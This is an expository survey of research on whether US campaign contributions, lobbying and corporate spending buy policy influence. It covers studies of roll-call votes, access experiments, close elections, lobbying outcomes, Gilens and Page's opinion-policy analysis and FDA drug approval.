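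Campaign money has remained small relative to federal spending. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, report that candidates and parties raised nearly $3 billion for the 2000 federal elections, or about 0.15 per cent of that year's federal spending of $2 trillion. The 2024 federal elections cost around $15 billion, including spending by outside groups, which was still only about 0.2 per cent of federal spending of almost $7 trillion.

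### The implied rate of return

The puzzle is more striking for individual industries. The table compares what four industries gave in the 2000 elections with the federal support they received around the same time, using figures that Ansolabehere and colleagues collected.

| Industry | Contributions | Federal support | Support per dollar given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contractors | $13.2 million | $134 billion in contracts | about $10,000 |
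| Crop producers and processors | $3.3 million | $22.1 billion in loans and price supports | about $6,700 |
| Dairy producers | $1.3 million | almost $1 billion in price supports | about $770 |
| Oil and gas | $33.6 million | $1.7 billion in energy subsidies | about $50 |

The last column exaggerates the return. Defence contractors have to build the weapons, some of the energy subsidies went to other fuels, and Congress would have provided much of this support without any donations. What a donor buys is a better chance of getting the policy. If V is the policy's value, C the contribution and Δp the increase in the chance of getting it, the rate of return is

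r = (Δp × V − C) / C.

If the dairy producers' $1.3 million had made the whole difference between getting $1 billion and getting nothing, Δp would be 1 and the return would be about 77,000 per cent. For an ordinary return of 20 per cent, the money would only have had to raise their chances by about a sixth of a percentage point. So either donors were passing up enormous profits or their money did very little. (Sugar growers are a more extreme case, having given $192,000 in 1985 for a program worth more than $5 billion over five years.)

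If contributions were this profitable, donors would give more and other companies would start giving. Legal limits don't explain why this hasn't happened. Companies, unions and trade associations give through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations from managers or members. In 2000 a PAC could give a candidate $10,000 per two-year election cycle, but the average gift was $1,700, and only 4 per cent of gifts were at or near the limit. If every active corporate, union and trade PAC had given the maximum to every member of Congress seeking re-election, the total would have been roughly $10 billion, 40 times what they gave. Of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, 40 per cent had no PAC.

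### Donors who fund their friends

Researchers have usually looked for influence by checking whether legislators who receive more money from a group vote with it more often. As with the sugar growers, though, donors may simply be supporting people who already agree with them.

Suppose 100 legislators are friendly to banks and vote with them 80 per cent of the time, while another 100 are hostile and vote with them 20 per cent of the time. Banks give money to 75 of the friendly legislators and 25 of the hostile ones, and nobody changes a vote because of it. The recipients will vote with the banks 65 per cent of the time, and the other legislators 35 per cent of the time. A researcher who compared only these two rates would wrongly attribute the 30-point gap to the money.

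Comparing the votes of recipients with those of other legislators can also understate the effect of contributions. If groups give to legislators whose support is in doubt and win some of them over, recipients may look no friendlier than anyone else. Some donations also arrive after the vote, as a reward, which makes it hard to tell which caused which.

Ansolabehere and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing members of the House with themselves. They used the scores that the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave members between 1978 and 1994 for voting its way, on a scale from 0 to 100. In simplified form, their model is

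score = member's usual score + effect of the year + b × contributions.

Adjusting for each member's usual score accounts for members who have always favored business, so b measures only whether a member's score changes when contributions change. Without this adjustment, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a score at most 2 points higher, and an extra $50,000 from union PACs with a score about 6 points lower. Replacing a Democrat with a Republican was associated with an increase of more than 30 points. With the adjustment, the effects of both corporate and union money were tiny and statistically insignificant.

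However, the method misses influence that stays constant. If a company gives a member the same amount in every cycle and gets the same loyalty in return, the model attributes the loyalty to the member's own opinion. The researchers also predicted contributions from how close a member's elections were and how powerful the member was in the House, and used the predictions in place of the real amounts. The results were similar, but this approach assumes that a close election affects votes only through fund-raising. A member at risk of losing may also vote differently to please constituents.

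### Earlier studies of roll-call votes

The same article lists 36 earlier studies of contributions and roll-call votes. In three-quarters of the tests, contributions either had no statistically significant effect or were associated with less support for the donors' position. The researchers called the evidence that contributions substantially influence votes "rather thin."

*Campaign Finance* (Weschle 2023) reports that Thomas Stratmann pooled the same studies in 2005 and rejected the hypothesis that contributions have no effect. Both conclusions can come from the same evidence, because each study on its own may be too small to detect a modest effect that shows up when all of them are combined. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, chance alone would produce a significant result in the expected direction in about 2.5 per cent of tests, but about 25 per cent of the tests in these studies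 produced one.

But pooling cannot remove a bias that the studies share, so if most of them failed to account fully for donors' preference for friendly legislators, the pooled result is biased too. Fourteen of the studies covered only one or two votes, and 32 of their 48 estimates were significant in the expected direction. In the studies of three or more votes that reported a count, only 92 of 424 were. Money may matter most on the votes that donors care about, or researchers may have picked votes where they already suspected influence, and journals may have preferred striking results.

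### Giving as consumption

Ansolabehere and colleagues argue that giving is mainly a form of consumption, like supporting a charity or public radio. People give because they care about the cause, find an election exciting or have a friend who asks them. In 2000 individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion. Some 21 million people gave an average of $115 each, too little for most of them to have expected a subsidy in return.

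If contributions are a form of consumption, they should rise with people's income. If they are an investment in policy, they should rise with the size of government. Income and government spending had grown almost in step nationally, so national figures could not separate the two explanations. The researchers instead looked at changes within states, using elections for governor from 1976 to 2000. A 1 per cent rise in income per person was associated with a rise of about 1.2 per cent in campaign spending per person, and state government spending had no separate effect. Senior executives, who are rich and have a direct interest in policy, gave at much the same rate as the country as a whole. A group of 94 executives at 12 large companies donated about 0.05 per cent of their pay, compared with 0.04 per cent of national income for all campaigns.

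This evidence explains the total amount contributed better than it explains what companies do. PACs favour committee chairs and likely winners, as an investor would, and Ansolabehere and colleagues accept that some PACs may earn a reasonable return on small contributions. They think the return stays small because candidates who need more money can get it from individuals. PACs provided 46 per cent of the money in safe House seats but only 31 per cent in close races, where candidates needed money most.

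Candidates now depend much less on people giving $115. Weschle reports that more than 8 million Americans gave $200 or more in 2020, up from around 1.5 million in 2006, and that the richest 0.01 per cent of households provided over 40 per cent of individual contributions in 2012. In one survey, 98 per cent of individual donors said that agreeing with the candidate was an important reason for giving, so most of this giving may still be consumption. But a candidate who turns from PACs to very rich individuals still faces pressure from donors.

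### An experiment on access

Donors may be paying for access to legislators rather than for votes. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, tested this with a randomised experiment, which avoids the problem that donors may give to legislators who are already friendly to them. In the summer of 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning organisation, emailed 191 House offices to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone due to attend had given money to political campaigns. The email described the attendees as local campaign donors to a randomly chosen third of the offices, and as local constituents to the rest.

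| Most senior person offered | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| The representative or chief of staff | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member or the representative | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The donors were not much more likely to get a meeting, but the people they met were more senior. The percentages in the second row represent only eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though chance would produce a gap this large less than 1 per cent of the time.

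The experiment provides little evidence about whether contributions affect laws. Only nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, in equal proportions in the two groups, and the House never voted on it. The offices may also have read the word "donors" as a sign that the organisation cared more about the bill. On the other hand, the email did not claim that anyone had given to the representative, and people who hand over large cheques in person probably get better access than the donors in the experiment did.

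### The price of a tariff

Economists have also tried to infer the influence of money from the laws themselves. In Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's "protection for sale" model of 1994, industries offer contributions in exchange for tariffs, and the government chooses policy to maximise

G = C + aW,

where C is total contributions, W is the welfare of the whole country in dollars, and a is the weight on welfare. A government that cared only about money would have an a of zero. Goldberg and Maggi (1997), in *Protection for Sale*, fitted the model to American trade barriers in 1983 and estimated that a was between 50 and 88. Contributions counted for something, but a dollar of public welfare counted for at least 50 times as much as a dollar of contributions.

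This protects consumers less than it seems to. In the model, moving a dollar from consumers to producers leaves W unchanged, and only waste reduces it. Suppose a tariff transfers $100 million and wastes another $1 million. If a is 50, the producers would have to contribute $50 million to make up for the waste, and they would still come out $50 million ahead. If the tariff wasted $3 million, they would have to contribute $150 million, which is more than they would gain from it.

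Real contributions are far below these amounts, so the model explains the pattern of trade barriers better than the sums donors pay. It also cannot explain every industry with one average weight. Lewer and Parrish estimate that the sugar program wastes $227 million a year, so at that weight growers would have to contribute over $11 billion to keep a gain of $2.7 billion. Congress must value the growers for some other reason, such as the votes of farm states.

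### Company value after close elections

If politicians repay their corporate donors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it supported wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this in a 2020 study. Successful companies are better at backing winners, so the researchers relied on close elections, as Lee and colleagues had.

*When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (Kellogg Insight, 2017) describes a study of 18,744 races between 1980 and 2010. When a candidate won, the share prices of companies that had donated to the campaign rose by an average of 0.05 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers say they can rule out an effect larger than 0.3 per cent of a company's value. Because powerful members seldom face close races, the researchers also followed betting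 odds in Senate campaigns, and found no sign that share prices moved with a candidate's chances.

The results are good evidence that companies do not get large favours from the typical politician they support, but weaker evidence that contributing is a bad investment. The median company in the study was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 in an election cycle. A gain of 0.05 per cent would be worth $500,000 to it, more than 130 times its contribution, and the largest effect consistent with the results would be worth $3 million. The test is too imprecise to detect even some very high returns on contributions, so it leaves part of Tullock's puzzle unsolved.

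Akey (2013), in *Valuing Changes in Political Networks*, got a very different result by studying close special elections, which fill vacant seats at unusual times. He found a gap of 1.7 to 6.8 per cent of company value between the donors of winners and losers. No other races move share prices on the day of a special election, but there are few such elections to study. For a $1 billion company, the gap would mean that one extra friend in Congress was worth $17 million to $68 million. That is hard to believe of an average member, and the much larger study rules it out as a typical effect. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Contributions* also points to small effects, because key decisions on campaign finance rules immediately affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving but made no apparent difference to the share prices of the companies concerned.

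Studies of close elections can detect political favours when they are large. *The Spoils of Victory* (2015) found that Brazilian public works companies that backed a winning candidate from the ruling Workers' Party could expect extra contracts worth at least 14 times their donations. *The Economic Returns of Firms' Political Connections* (Braga de Melo and Pinho Neto, 2026) found that Brazilian companies with ties to the winner of a close mayoral race also gained contracts, though some of those ties came from supplying the campaign or from an owner's party membership instead of a donation. Both studies counted contracts, which are easier to trace to a politician than a change in a company's total value, so the contrast with the United States is only suggestive.

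### Amendments and other details

Defenders of the claim about legislators argue that most of this research wrongly focuses on roll-call votes on whole bills. Those votes are public, and both donor and politician have reason to hide a favour. A politician could more easily change a sentence in committee, much as the "local coal" amendment helped high-sulphur producers in 1977.

Researchers have tested this repeatedly, and Weschle reviews much of the work. When a lobbying group hosts a fund-raiser for a senator, the senator is more likely to introduce committee amendments that closely resemble the group's wording. A 2020 study found that the drafters of a bill were more likely to act on comments from groups that donate. In a 2022 study, politicians were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to work on bills that a company had lobbied on if the company or its employees had given them money.

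Most of these results are still open to the objection about friends, since a group will choose to raise money for a senator who likes its ideas. A 2019 study by Kaplan and others is more convincing. It found no link between contributions and votes in normal times, but after natural disasters, when the press and public pay less attention to Congress, legislators became more likely to vote with their donors. A disaster does not make a legislator agree with a bank or an oil company. It could affect which bills come up for a vote, but the finding fits Downs's account of inattentive voters.

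Weschle concludes from this newer research that contributions do win access and influence, contrary to the older view, though he says it is less clear how much the benefits matter to companies' profits. There is now fairly good evidence that contributions influence the details of law, but still no evidence that this influence accounts for most of the law.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

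A donor may benefit from having money without spending it. Suppose an industry can credibly promise to spend $10 million against any senator who opposes it. If every senator gives in, the industry spends nothing, and a researcher who compares contributions with votes will find no connection. Kalla and Broockman similarly note that a legislator may treat someone well in the hope of a first donation, or to stop a donation to an opponent. Politicians can make threats too, by hinting at regulation or hostile hearings unless an industry contributes. They could then collect money without changing any policy.

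These possibilities could explain why so little money changes hands, but they could also explain almost any other amount. *What Is the Place of Corporate Money in Democratic Politics?* (Ansolabehere 2013) describes the two extremes. If many politicians compete for one firm's support, a tiny contribution can earn an enormous return, while under other assumptions politicians receive enormous sums for doing nothing. The first extreme requires that no other firm can offer money too, which is unrealistic for most issues in Washington.

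Direct tests are hard because a successful threat leaves no payment to record. The access experiment offers some indirect support, since offices responded to donors who had not necessarily given to them. A better test is whether policy changes when the law suddenly makes large threats possible.

### Unlimited outside spending since 2010

In January 2010, the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United v. Federal Election Commission* that corporations and unions may spend as much as they like on elections, provided they do not coordinate with a candidate. Kalla and Broockman report that independent groups spent over $1 billion in 2012, more than twice as much as in 2008. In 2024 such groups spent more than $4 billion.

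The ruling also ended bans on independent corporate spending in some states, while other states had never had one, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after. Gilens and colleagues (2021) found that the states forced to drop their bans went on to lower corporate taxes and pass fewer laws favourable to people who sue companies. Because they compared laws instead of donations, their results would include the effect of threats to spend as well as actual spending, though they cannot separate the two. However, Republicans won heavily in the states in 2010, and if they gained more ground in the states with bans for other reasons, taxes might have fallen anyway. Fouirnaies and Fowler (2022) studied insurance companies under changing state rules and found that some outcomes moved in the companies' favour while others did not change.

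Investors do not seem to have expected much from the ruling. A 2011 study found no unusual rise in the share prices of politically active companies after it, and Fowler and his colleagues found no benefit from backing winning candidates before or after 2010. One reason may be that companies already had other ways to spend. *Spillovers from Regulating Corporate Campaign Contributions* (Fremeth, Richter and Schaufele, 2018) found that contribution limits push the companies they constrain toward other political spending, such as lobbying. Even in 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent ten times as much on lobbying as on PAC contributions.

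Outside money may have its largest effect on who wins. Several studies in Weschle's review found that ending the state bans raised Republican candidates' chances of winning by 3 to 4 percentage points. A company that wants lower taxes can get them by helping to elect candidates who already favor them, without changing any legislator's mind. This fits the evidence from close elections that voters choose between politicians more than they influence them. Comparing each member's votes over time, as Ansolabehere and colleagues did, would miss this kind of influence completely, because the money affects who wins the seat before the member casts a first vote.

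## Who wins in Washington: lobbying, the rich and the average citizen

Interest groups spend much more on lobbying the federal government than on political contributions. Lobbying spending was about $2 billion a year in the early 2000s, according to *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). A test of the strong thesis must count winners and losers across many issues, and this book is one of two large studies that do so. The other, by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, compares federal policy with the opinions of rich and middle-income Americans.

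### A random sample of lobbying

Research on lobbying often starts from a scandal or a recorded vote, so it leaves out the many proposals that lead to neither. To avoid this, Baumgartner and colleagues took a random sample of the issues lobbyists were working on. They chose organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, giving the most active the highest chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on.

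This produced 98 issues between 1999 and 2002, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. Only 51 reached a floor vote in either chamber, so a study of roll-call votes would have missed nearly half. More than 70 per cent of the issues had no television coverage.

The researchers divided the people involved in each issue into sides, each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. They found 214 sides and 2,221 important advocates, about 40 per cent of whom were government officials. For each organisation they recorded lobbying expenses, campaign contributions, members, assets and the number of recent officials it employed as lobbyists. They followed every issue for about four years.

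Policy was unchanged on almost seven in ten issues after two years and on six in ten after four. When it did change within four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones.

The table shows how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted.

| Resource | Issues compared | Side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Committee leaders and senior agency officials as allies | 55 | 56% |
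| Recent officials employed as lobbyists | 40 | 55% |
| Members | 64 | 53% |
| Lobbying expenses | 64 | 52% |
| Business assets and income | 37 | 48% |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47% |
| Party leaders and the White House as allies | 31 | 45% |

None of these percentages differs significantly from 50. The researchers wrote that if money bought influence, the richer side should win 80 per cent of the time, or at least 60. Their data rule out 80 per cent but not 60, because with 64 issues chance can move the result by about 12 points either way. A measured 52 per cent is therefore compatible with a true rate a little above 60.

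The correlations were also weak. For individual organisations, the highest correlation between any resource and success was 0.08, for business assets, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in outcomes. According to the publisher's synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Support from committee leaders and senior agency officials predicted a side's success somewhat better, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18 on three of the four measures.

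### Why the richer side often loses

Rich organisations often share a side with poor ones. Telephone companies paid for a campaign to abolish a 3 per cent tax on phone bills and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to represent it in public, but the campaign failed. Drug companies and AIDS activists, who usually oppose each other, joined to ask Congress to pay for medicine for uninsured patients. Each company contributed $5,000 to the lobbying and each activist group $500, and they succeeded. The correlation between an organisation's resources and those of its allies was only 0.05 to 0.31, depending on the resource. Since everyone on a side gets the same result, mixed coalitions make it nearly impossible to predict from an organisation's own wealth whether it will win.

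Groups also call on their own allies when they see a rival gaining ground, and on most of the 98 issues the two sides ended up with similar resources. One side had a large advantage on only 19. That side got the change it wanted on five issues out of 12 and successfully defended existing policy on six out of seven. Baumgartner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the wealthy side tends to win lopsided contests, but the numbers are too small to support much. Policy changed at about the same rate, five out of 12, across all the issues. And if existing policy normally survives 60 per cent of the time, there is about a one in six chance that it would survive on at least six issues out of seven by luck alone.

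Defending existing policy is also easier than changing it. A bill usually has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber, and then be approved by the president. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each of those five stages, it would become law only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), while its opponents would need to win only once. Supporters also have to get busy legislators to pay attention. These obstacles create status quo bias, the tendency of existing policy to survive whichever side has more resources. American farm groups, for example, have pressed for freer trade with Cuba for decades but have won only small concessions, because Cuban-American voters in Florida oppose freer trade and presidential candidates need to win the state.

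### Earlier victories and missing issues

A study of new lobbying battles will not detect the power of groups that won their battles long ago. For example, an industry's influence may have already moved policy to 70 on a scale where 0 is what the public wants and 100 is what the industry wants. If the industry now lobbies for 80, its critics lobby for 60, and each side wins half the time, a researcher would find that money has no effect, even though policy is close to what the industry wants.

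Baumgartner and colleagues make this point themselves and say the existing balance is often quite unfair. In an interview with UNC Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine, Baumgartner said that most major policies already favour rich corporations and that the problem is the accumulated bias. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) adds that the top-spending groups have a reason to keep spending, which is to protect their earlier success. The sugar growers fit this description well. Each failed attempt to cut their program would count as another victory for the status quo, but the price that matters to shoppers is the one the program already sets.

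However, the argument needs evidence about how each policy began. Otherwise a defender of capture theory could treat every surviving law as an old victory for business, and no result could count against the theory. Status quo bias protects whichever side won last, as oil refiners found when environmentalists and car makers secured a rule reducing sulphur in petrol near the end of the Clinton administration. The refiners had opposed the rule, but they then had to overcome the status quo to remove it, and they made no serious attempt in Congress to repeal it.

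Other issues may never reach open conflict. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power both by winning public decisions and by keeping threatening issues from coming up for decision. Matthew Crenson looked for this second kind of power in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). East Chicago, an Indiana steel town with several large employers, adopted an air pollution law in 1949. Neighbouring Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, did not adopt one until 1962, although the company had done little open lobbying. Crenson concluded that the company's reputation was enough to delay the law. The comparison is suggestive, but people in a town with one big employer may also sincerely worry more about jobs than smoke.

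A sample that starts with lobbyists cannot include an issue on which nobody lobbies. Corporations, trade associations and professional groups named 74 per cent of the 98 issues. About a fifth of the issues concerned health, while the public at the time named crime and the economy as the country's biggest problems. This mismatch is weak evidence of hidden power, because states handle most crime policy and people who name a problem in a poll may not have any federal law in mind. The absence of issues that matter to the poor is stronger evidence. According to a Cato Institute review, the book argues that these issues are missing from the congressional agenda, and that money assures a group a part in the debate even if it doesn't bring victory.

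The study is a limited test of the group claim because Olson's main prediction was that large, scattered groups would fail to organise, and groups that never organised are largely absent from the data. Among the groups that did organise, producers had no reliable advantage. Citizen groups made up 26 per cent of the important interest groups, although they spent about $178,000 each on lobbying, compared with more than $1 million for the average corporation. Olson may therefore be right about which groups organise to lobby, even if his theory is a poor guide to which of them succeed.

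### What lobbying is worth to those who pay for it

Companies would be unlikely to spend so much on lobbying if it achieved nothing. Kang (2016), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, collected data on all federal energy legislation and all lobbying by the energy sector in the 2007–2008 Congress. She fitted a model in which companies choose how much to spend to change the chance that a policy becomes law. Lobbying had a statistically significant but very small effect on that chance, 0.05 per cent according to a summary from the London School of Economics. But Kang estimates that the average return on lobbying spending was more than 130 per cent.

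In an invented example, a company spends $500,000 on lobbying, which raises the chance of a favourable policy by 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000. If the policy is worth $2.3 billion to the company, its expected gain is $1.15 million, a return of 130 per cent. A sample of 98 issues could not detect an effect this small, so Kang's result is compatible with that of Baumgartner and his co-authors. The return is also far below the thousands of per cent that people get by dividing federal support by campaign contributions. Kang's estimate of the return depends on her model of how companies decide what to spend, so it is less direct than a measured profit. Her study also excludes proposals that never became bills, and she suggests that the mere presence of well-equipped groups in Washington may keep some of these off the agenda.

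Clients also pay for connections. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, studied lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the revenue these lobbyists generated fell by 24 per cent. The drop was immediate and lasting, and it was larger if the senator was senior. LSE's *Putting a price on the value of Washington political connections* reports an average loss of $177,000, and more for lobbyists with ties to members of the committees that control taxes and spending.

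A lobbyist's knowledge of health policy or Senate procedure doesn't change when a senator retires, so the lost revenue must have come mostly from the connection. This fits the experiment in which donors met higher-ranking people in congressional offices, and it supports the part of the legislator claim that concerns access. It is weaker evidence about influence on laws, because the study measured what clients paid, not what they received. Clients may overestimate what a lobbyist's connection to a senator can do for them, though it would be surprising if experienced companies kept making that mistake for years.

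### Public opinion and policy from 1981 to 2002

Gilens and Page left lobbyists' own lists of issues aside and started from opinion polls. For *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) they used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured a proposed change in federal policy. They checked whether the change took place within four years. They then tested four theories of who influences policy. ("Pluralism" here is a description of how politics works, not a defence of it.)

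| Theory | Who has the influence |
|---|---|
| Majoritarian electoral democracy | Average citizens, through elections |
| Economic-elite domination | People with high incomes or wealth |
| Majoritarian pluralism | Interest groups that together represent the public fairly well |
| Biased pluralism | Interest groups, with business groups predominating |

Gilens and Page estimated the views of average citizens from people in the middle of the income distribution, and those of the "economic elite" from people at the 90th percentile. A household at that level earned about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars, so this elite consists largely of prosperous professionals, and billionaires are a tiny part of it. For interest groups, they counted how many powerful organisations favoured (F) or opposed (O) each change, giving half weight to mild positions, and calculated

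alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1).

The logarithm means that each extra group on the same side adds less than the one before.

They first related policy to each set of preferences alone, and then to all three at once.

| Preferences of | Coefficient alone | Coefficient with all three included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

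Average opinion seems to predict policy well when it is the only factor considered. When the views of the affluent and the positions of interest groups are included, the coefficient for average opinion falls almost to zero, while the other two hardly change. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens seem influential only because they often agree with the affluent. By their estimates, a change that a fifth of affluent people favoured had an 18 per cent chance of adoption, and one that four-fifths favoured had a 45 per cent chance. The views of average citizens made almost no difference to the odds. Journalists reported this as proof that the United States was an oligarchy, though Gilens and Page had not called it one.

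The model explains only 7.4 per cent of the variation in policy outcomes, and 23 per cent of the changes that neither income group favoured still took place. A model that explains so little can still show that the rich have more influence than others, but it makes it hard to argue that they dominate.

### When the rich and the middle disagree

Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, doubted that Gilens and Page's method could separate the influence of middle-income people from that of affluent people. The two groups' opinions had a correlation of 0.94, which Gilens and Page lowered to 0.78 by correcting for errors that the groups' survey answers share. Even then, their opinions rose and fell together on most issues, which left relatively few cases to show whose opinions policy followed.

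To test the method, Bashir created artificial data with the same correlations, so that he knew how much influence each group had. When he gave average citizens a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method still estimated it as close to zero in over 20 per cent of trials. When he raised the true coefficient to 0.56, the same as for interest groups, this still happened in more than 10 per cent of trials. The simulation shows only that the method could have missed real influence. By Bashir's own figures, the published result is about two and a half times as likely with a true coefficient of 0.03 as with one of 0.41. The evidence still favours Gilens and Page's conclusion, but much less strongly than their confidence suggested.

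A simple count made the result look even weaker. Majorities of the two income groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions, and middle-income people got the outcome they wanted on 47 per cent of those. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien made the same comparison in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) and stressed that the groups agree about 90 per cent of the time and that the affluent win only slightly more often when the groups disagree.

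The 47 per cent flatters average citizens, however, because they were more likely than the affluent to favour existing policy when the two disagreed. Policy stayed the same on 67 per cent of all 1,779 questions, so a group with no influence at all would win fairly often just by opposing change. Suppose average citizens defended existing policy on 60 per cent of the disputed questions. If policy ignored both groups and changed at its usual rate, average citizens would win

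0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 33% ≈ 53%

of the time. Their actual 47 per cent is a little worse than that. With only 185 cases the gap could be due to chance, but it points to a modest advantage for the affluent and makes the count less reassuring than it looks. The data also contain repeats. Bashir found at least nine questions about the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the wealthy.

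Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Suppose 70 per cent of the affluent and 55 per cent of the middle support one policy, while 45 per cent of the affluent and 30 per cent of the middle support another. The groups differ by 15 points on each policy, but both prefer the first, so a government that listened only to the affluent would rank them the same way as one that listened only to the middle. Enns found that the two groups typically ranked policies alike even on issues where their levels of support diverged, so policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had followed the middle.

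Gilens replied that people who get what they want only because richer people happen to want it too have "democracy by coincidence", and could lose it whenever the two groups disagree. He is right that getting the policy you want doesn't mean you influenced it, but the two sides are partly answering different questions. Who caused a policy matters a great deal when asking whether citizens control their government, but agreement still counts for something, whatever its cause, when asking whether the law reflects what most people want.

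*Not Just Money* (Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, 2021) found that German policy also follows the opinions of better-off citizens more closely, although private campaign money is much less important in Germany. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge* (Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, 2024) compared opinion and policy in many countries and reached the conclusion in its title. If the advantage appears even where campaign money matters less, it probably has other causes besides donations. Affluent people vote more, and most legislators are affluent themselves. If voters mainly influence policy by choosing who holds office, as the evidence on close elections suggests, a legislature of prosperous graduates could favour the prosperous without trading policy for anything. The findings of Gilens and Page therefore give the legislator claim less support than they seem to.

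### Unequal influence and capture by an industry

Capture means control of policy by a particular industry, and the most affluent tenth of Americans are not an industry. They number in the tens of millions, work in every kind of business and have no lobby of their own, so in Olson's terms they are as poorly placed to organise as the middle class. They also pay more when policy raises the price of sugar or airline tickets. The sugar program takes money from consumers at every income level, and a government that obeyed only affluent consumers would have little reason to keep it.

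Policy that follows affluent opinion may reflect what affluent people believe is good for the country rather than their financial interests. For example, median-income Americans often oppose foreign aid much more strongly than the affluent do, but few affluent people make money from it. If such opinions carry extra weight, the law favors one class's idea of the public good. This is a serious complaint about political equality, but it calls for a different remedy than capture by special interests does. Higher turnout among poorer voters might help, while stricter supervision of licensing boards or an end to import quotas would not.

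The interest-group coefficient of 0.56 is more relevant to capture, since many of the groups represent industries. But business has an advantage partly because it has more groups. After adjusting for how many groups of each kind took part, Gilens and Page found that a business group and a mass-membership group had roughly equal influence, but their list contained more business groups. That fits the modest version of the group claim, which is that producers organise more often than the public but do not win every time they compete. The polls are also poorly suited to detecting capture, because survey companies ask about things that ordinary people have heard of, such as taxes and wars, and hardly ever about things like the loan rate for raw cane sugar.

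## Drug approval and other tests of whether agencies are captured

Agencies write and apply many of the obscure rules that opinion polls miss. Researchers who look for capture usually begin by asking who gains from a regulation. Stigler recommended this in 1975, when he wrote that a regulation's intended effects "should be deduced from the actual effects." Roger Noll warned that this approach risks circular reasoning. Every regulation shifts income from some people to others, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for an organisation that represents them, will nearly always find both.

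If a drug regulator approves large companies' products faster than small companies' products, the large companies may have captured it. The same pattern could also arise because patients demanded those drugs, Congress imposed a deadline, or officials know more about companies whose products they have examined before. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied these possibilities at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 1938 has decided whether companies may sell a new prescription drug.

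### How a neutral regulator could favour large companies

Large drug companies get quicker decisions. Mary Olson found that among drugs approved from 1990 to 1992, those from companies with more employees and more FDA applications had spent less time under review. In *Protection without Capture*, Carpenter (2004) asked whether this could happen if no company had political influence.

In his model, the FDA guards its reputation for protecting patients, which it strengthened by refusing to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation and is hard to reverse, while delay angers patients and the company. Trial results gradually improve officials' estimate of how dangerous the drug is. Officials wait beyond the point where the drug's expected benefits exceed its expected harm, because waiting brings more information, which is worth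 more when they are less certain.

In simplified form, the FDA's uncertainty after t months of review is

uncertainty = 1 / (1 / (s + v) + t / σ²),

where s is the uncertainty about new drugs in general, v is the uncertainty about the company, and σ² is the amount of noise in the trial results. Carpenter sets v at 1 for a company with no record, and by his formula four approved drugs reduce it to 0.2. If s is 1 and σ² is 12 (invented values), the review of a newcomer's drug starts with an uncertainty of 2 and the review of the familiar company's drug with 1.2. The newcomer's drug needs four months of review just to reach 1.2. The advantage can be large enough that a company with a somewhat worse safety record than average gets its drug approved before an unknown company with an identical one.

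Large companies also tend to be the first to treat a disease, which gives them another advantage. Carpenter assumes that patients stop pressing the FDA once they have a drug that helps them. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug helps half of them, approving it satisfies 50,000 people. A second drug that helps 60 per cent would satisfy only 30,000 of the remaining 50,000, so officials have less reason to hurry even though the drug is better. The history of AIDS drugs supports the assumption. Patients protested at FDA headquarters while the agency was reviewing the drug ddI, but they protested at the New York Stock Exchange about the price of AZT, which was already on sale.

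Carpenter's model can be tested against capture theory. If he is right, the advantage of size should shrink once researchers account for a company's past applications, and the first drug for a disease should have a bigger advantage when its patients are better organised. Capture theory predicts that how well producers are organised will matter instead. In the first test, however, accounting for past applications may remove some of the effect of capture along with the effect of familiarity, because a company with many applications has also met officials many times and can probably afford more lobbyists. *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation* (Zucker 2010), a later article that Carpenter co-wrote, accepts that either capture or pressure from consumers could protect the first companies to enter a market. The two can also overlap, since some patient groups have links to drug companies,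 although Carpenter says that the vast majority do not.

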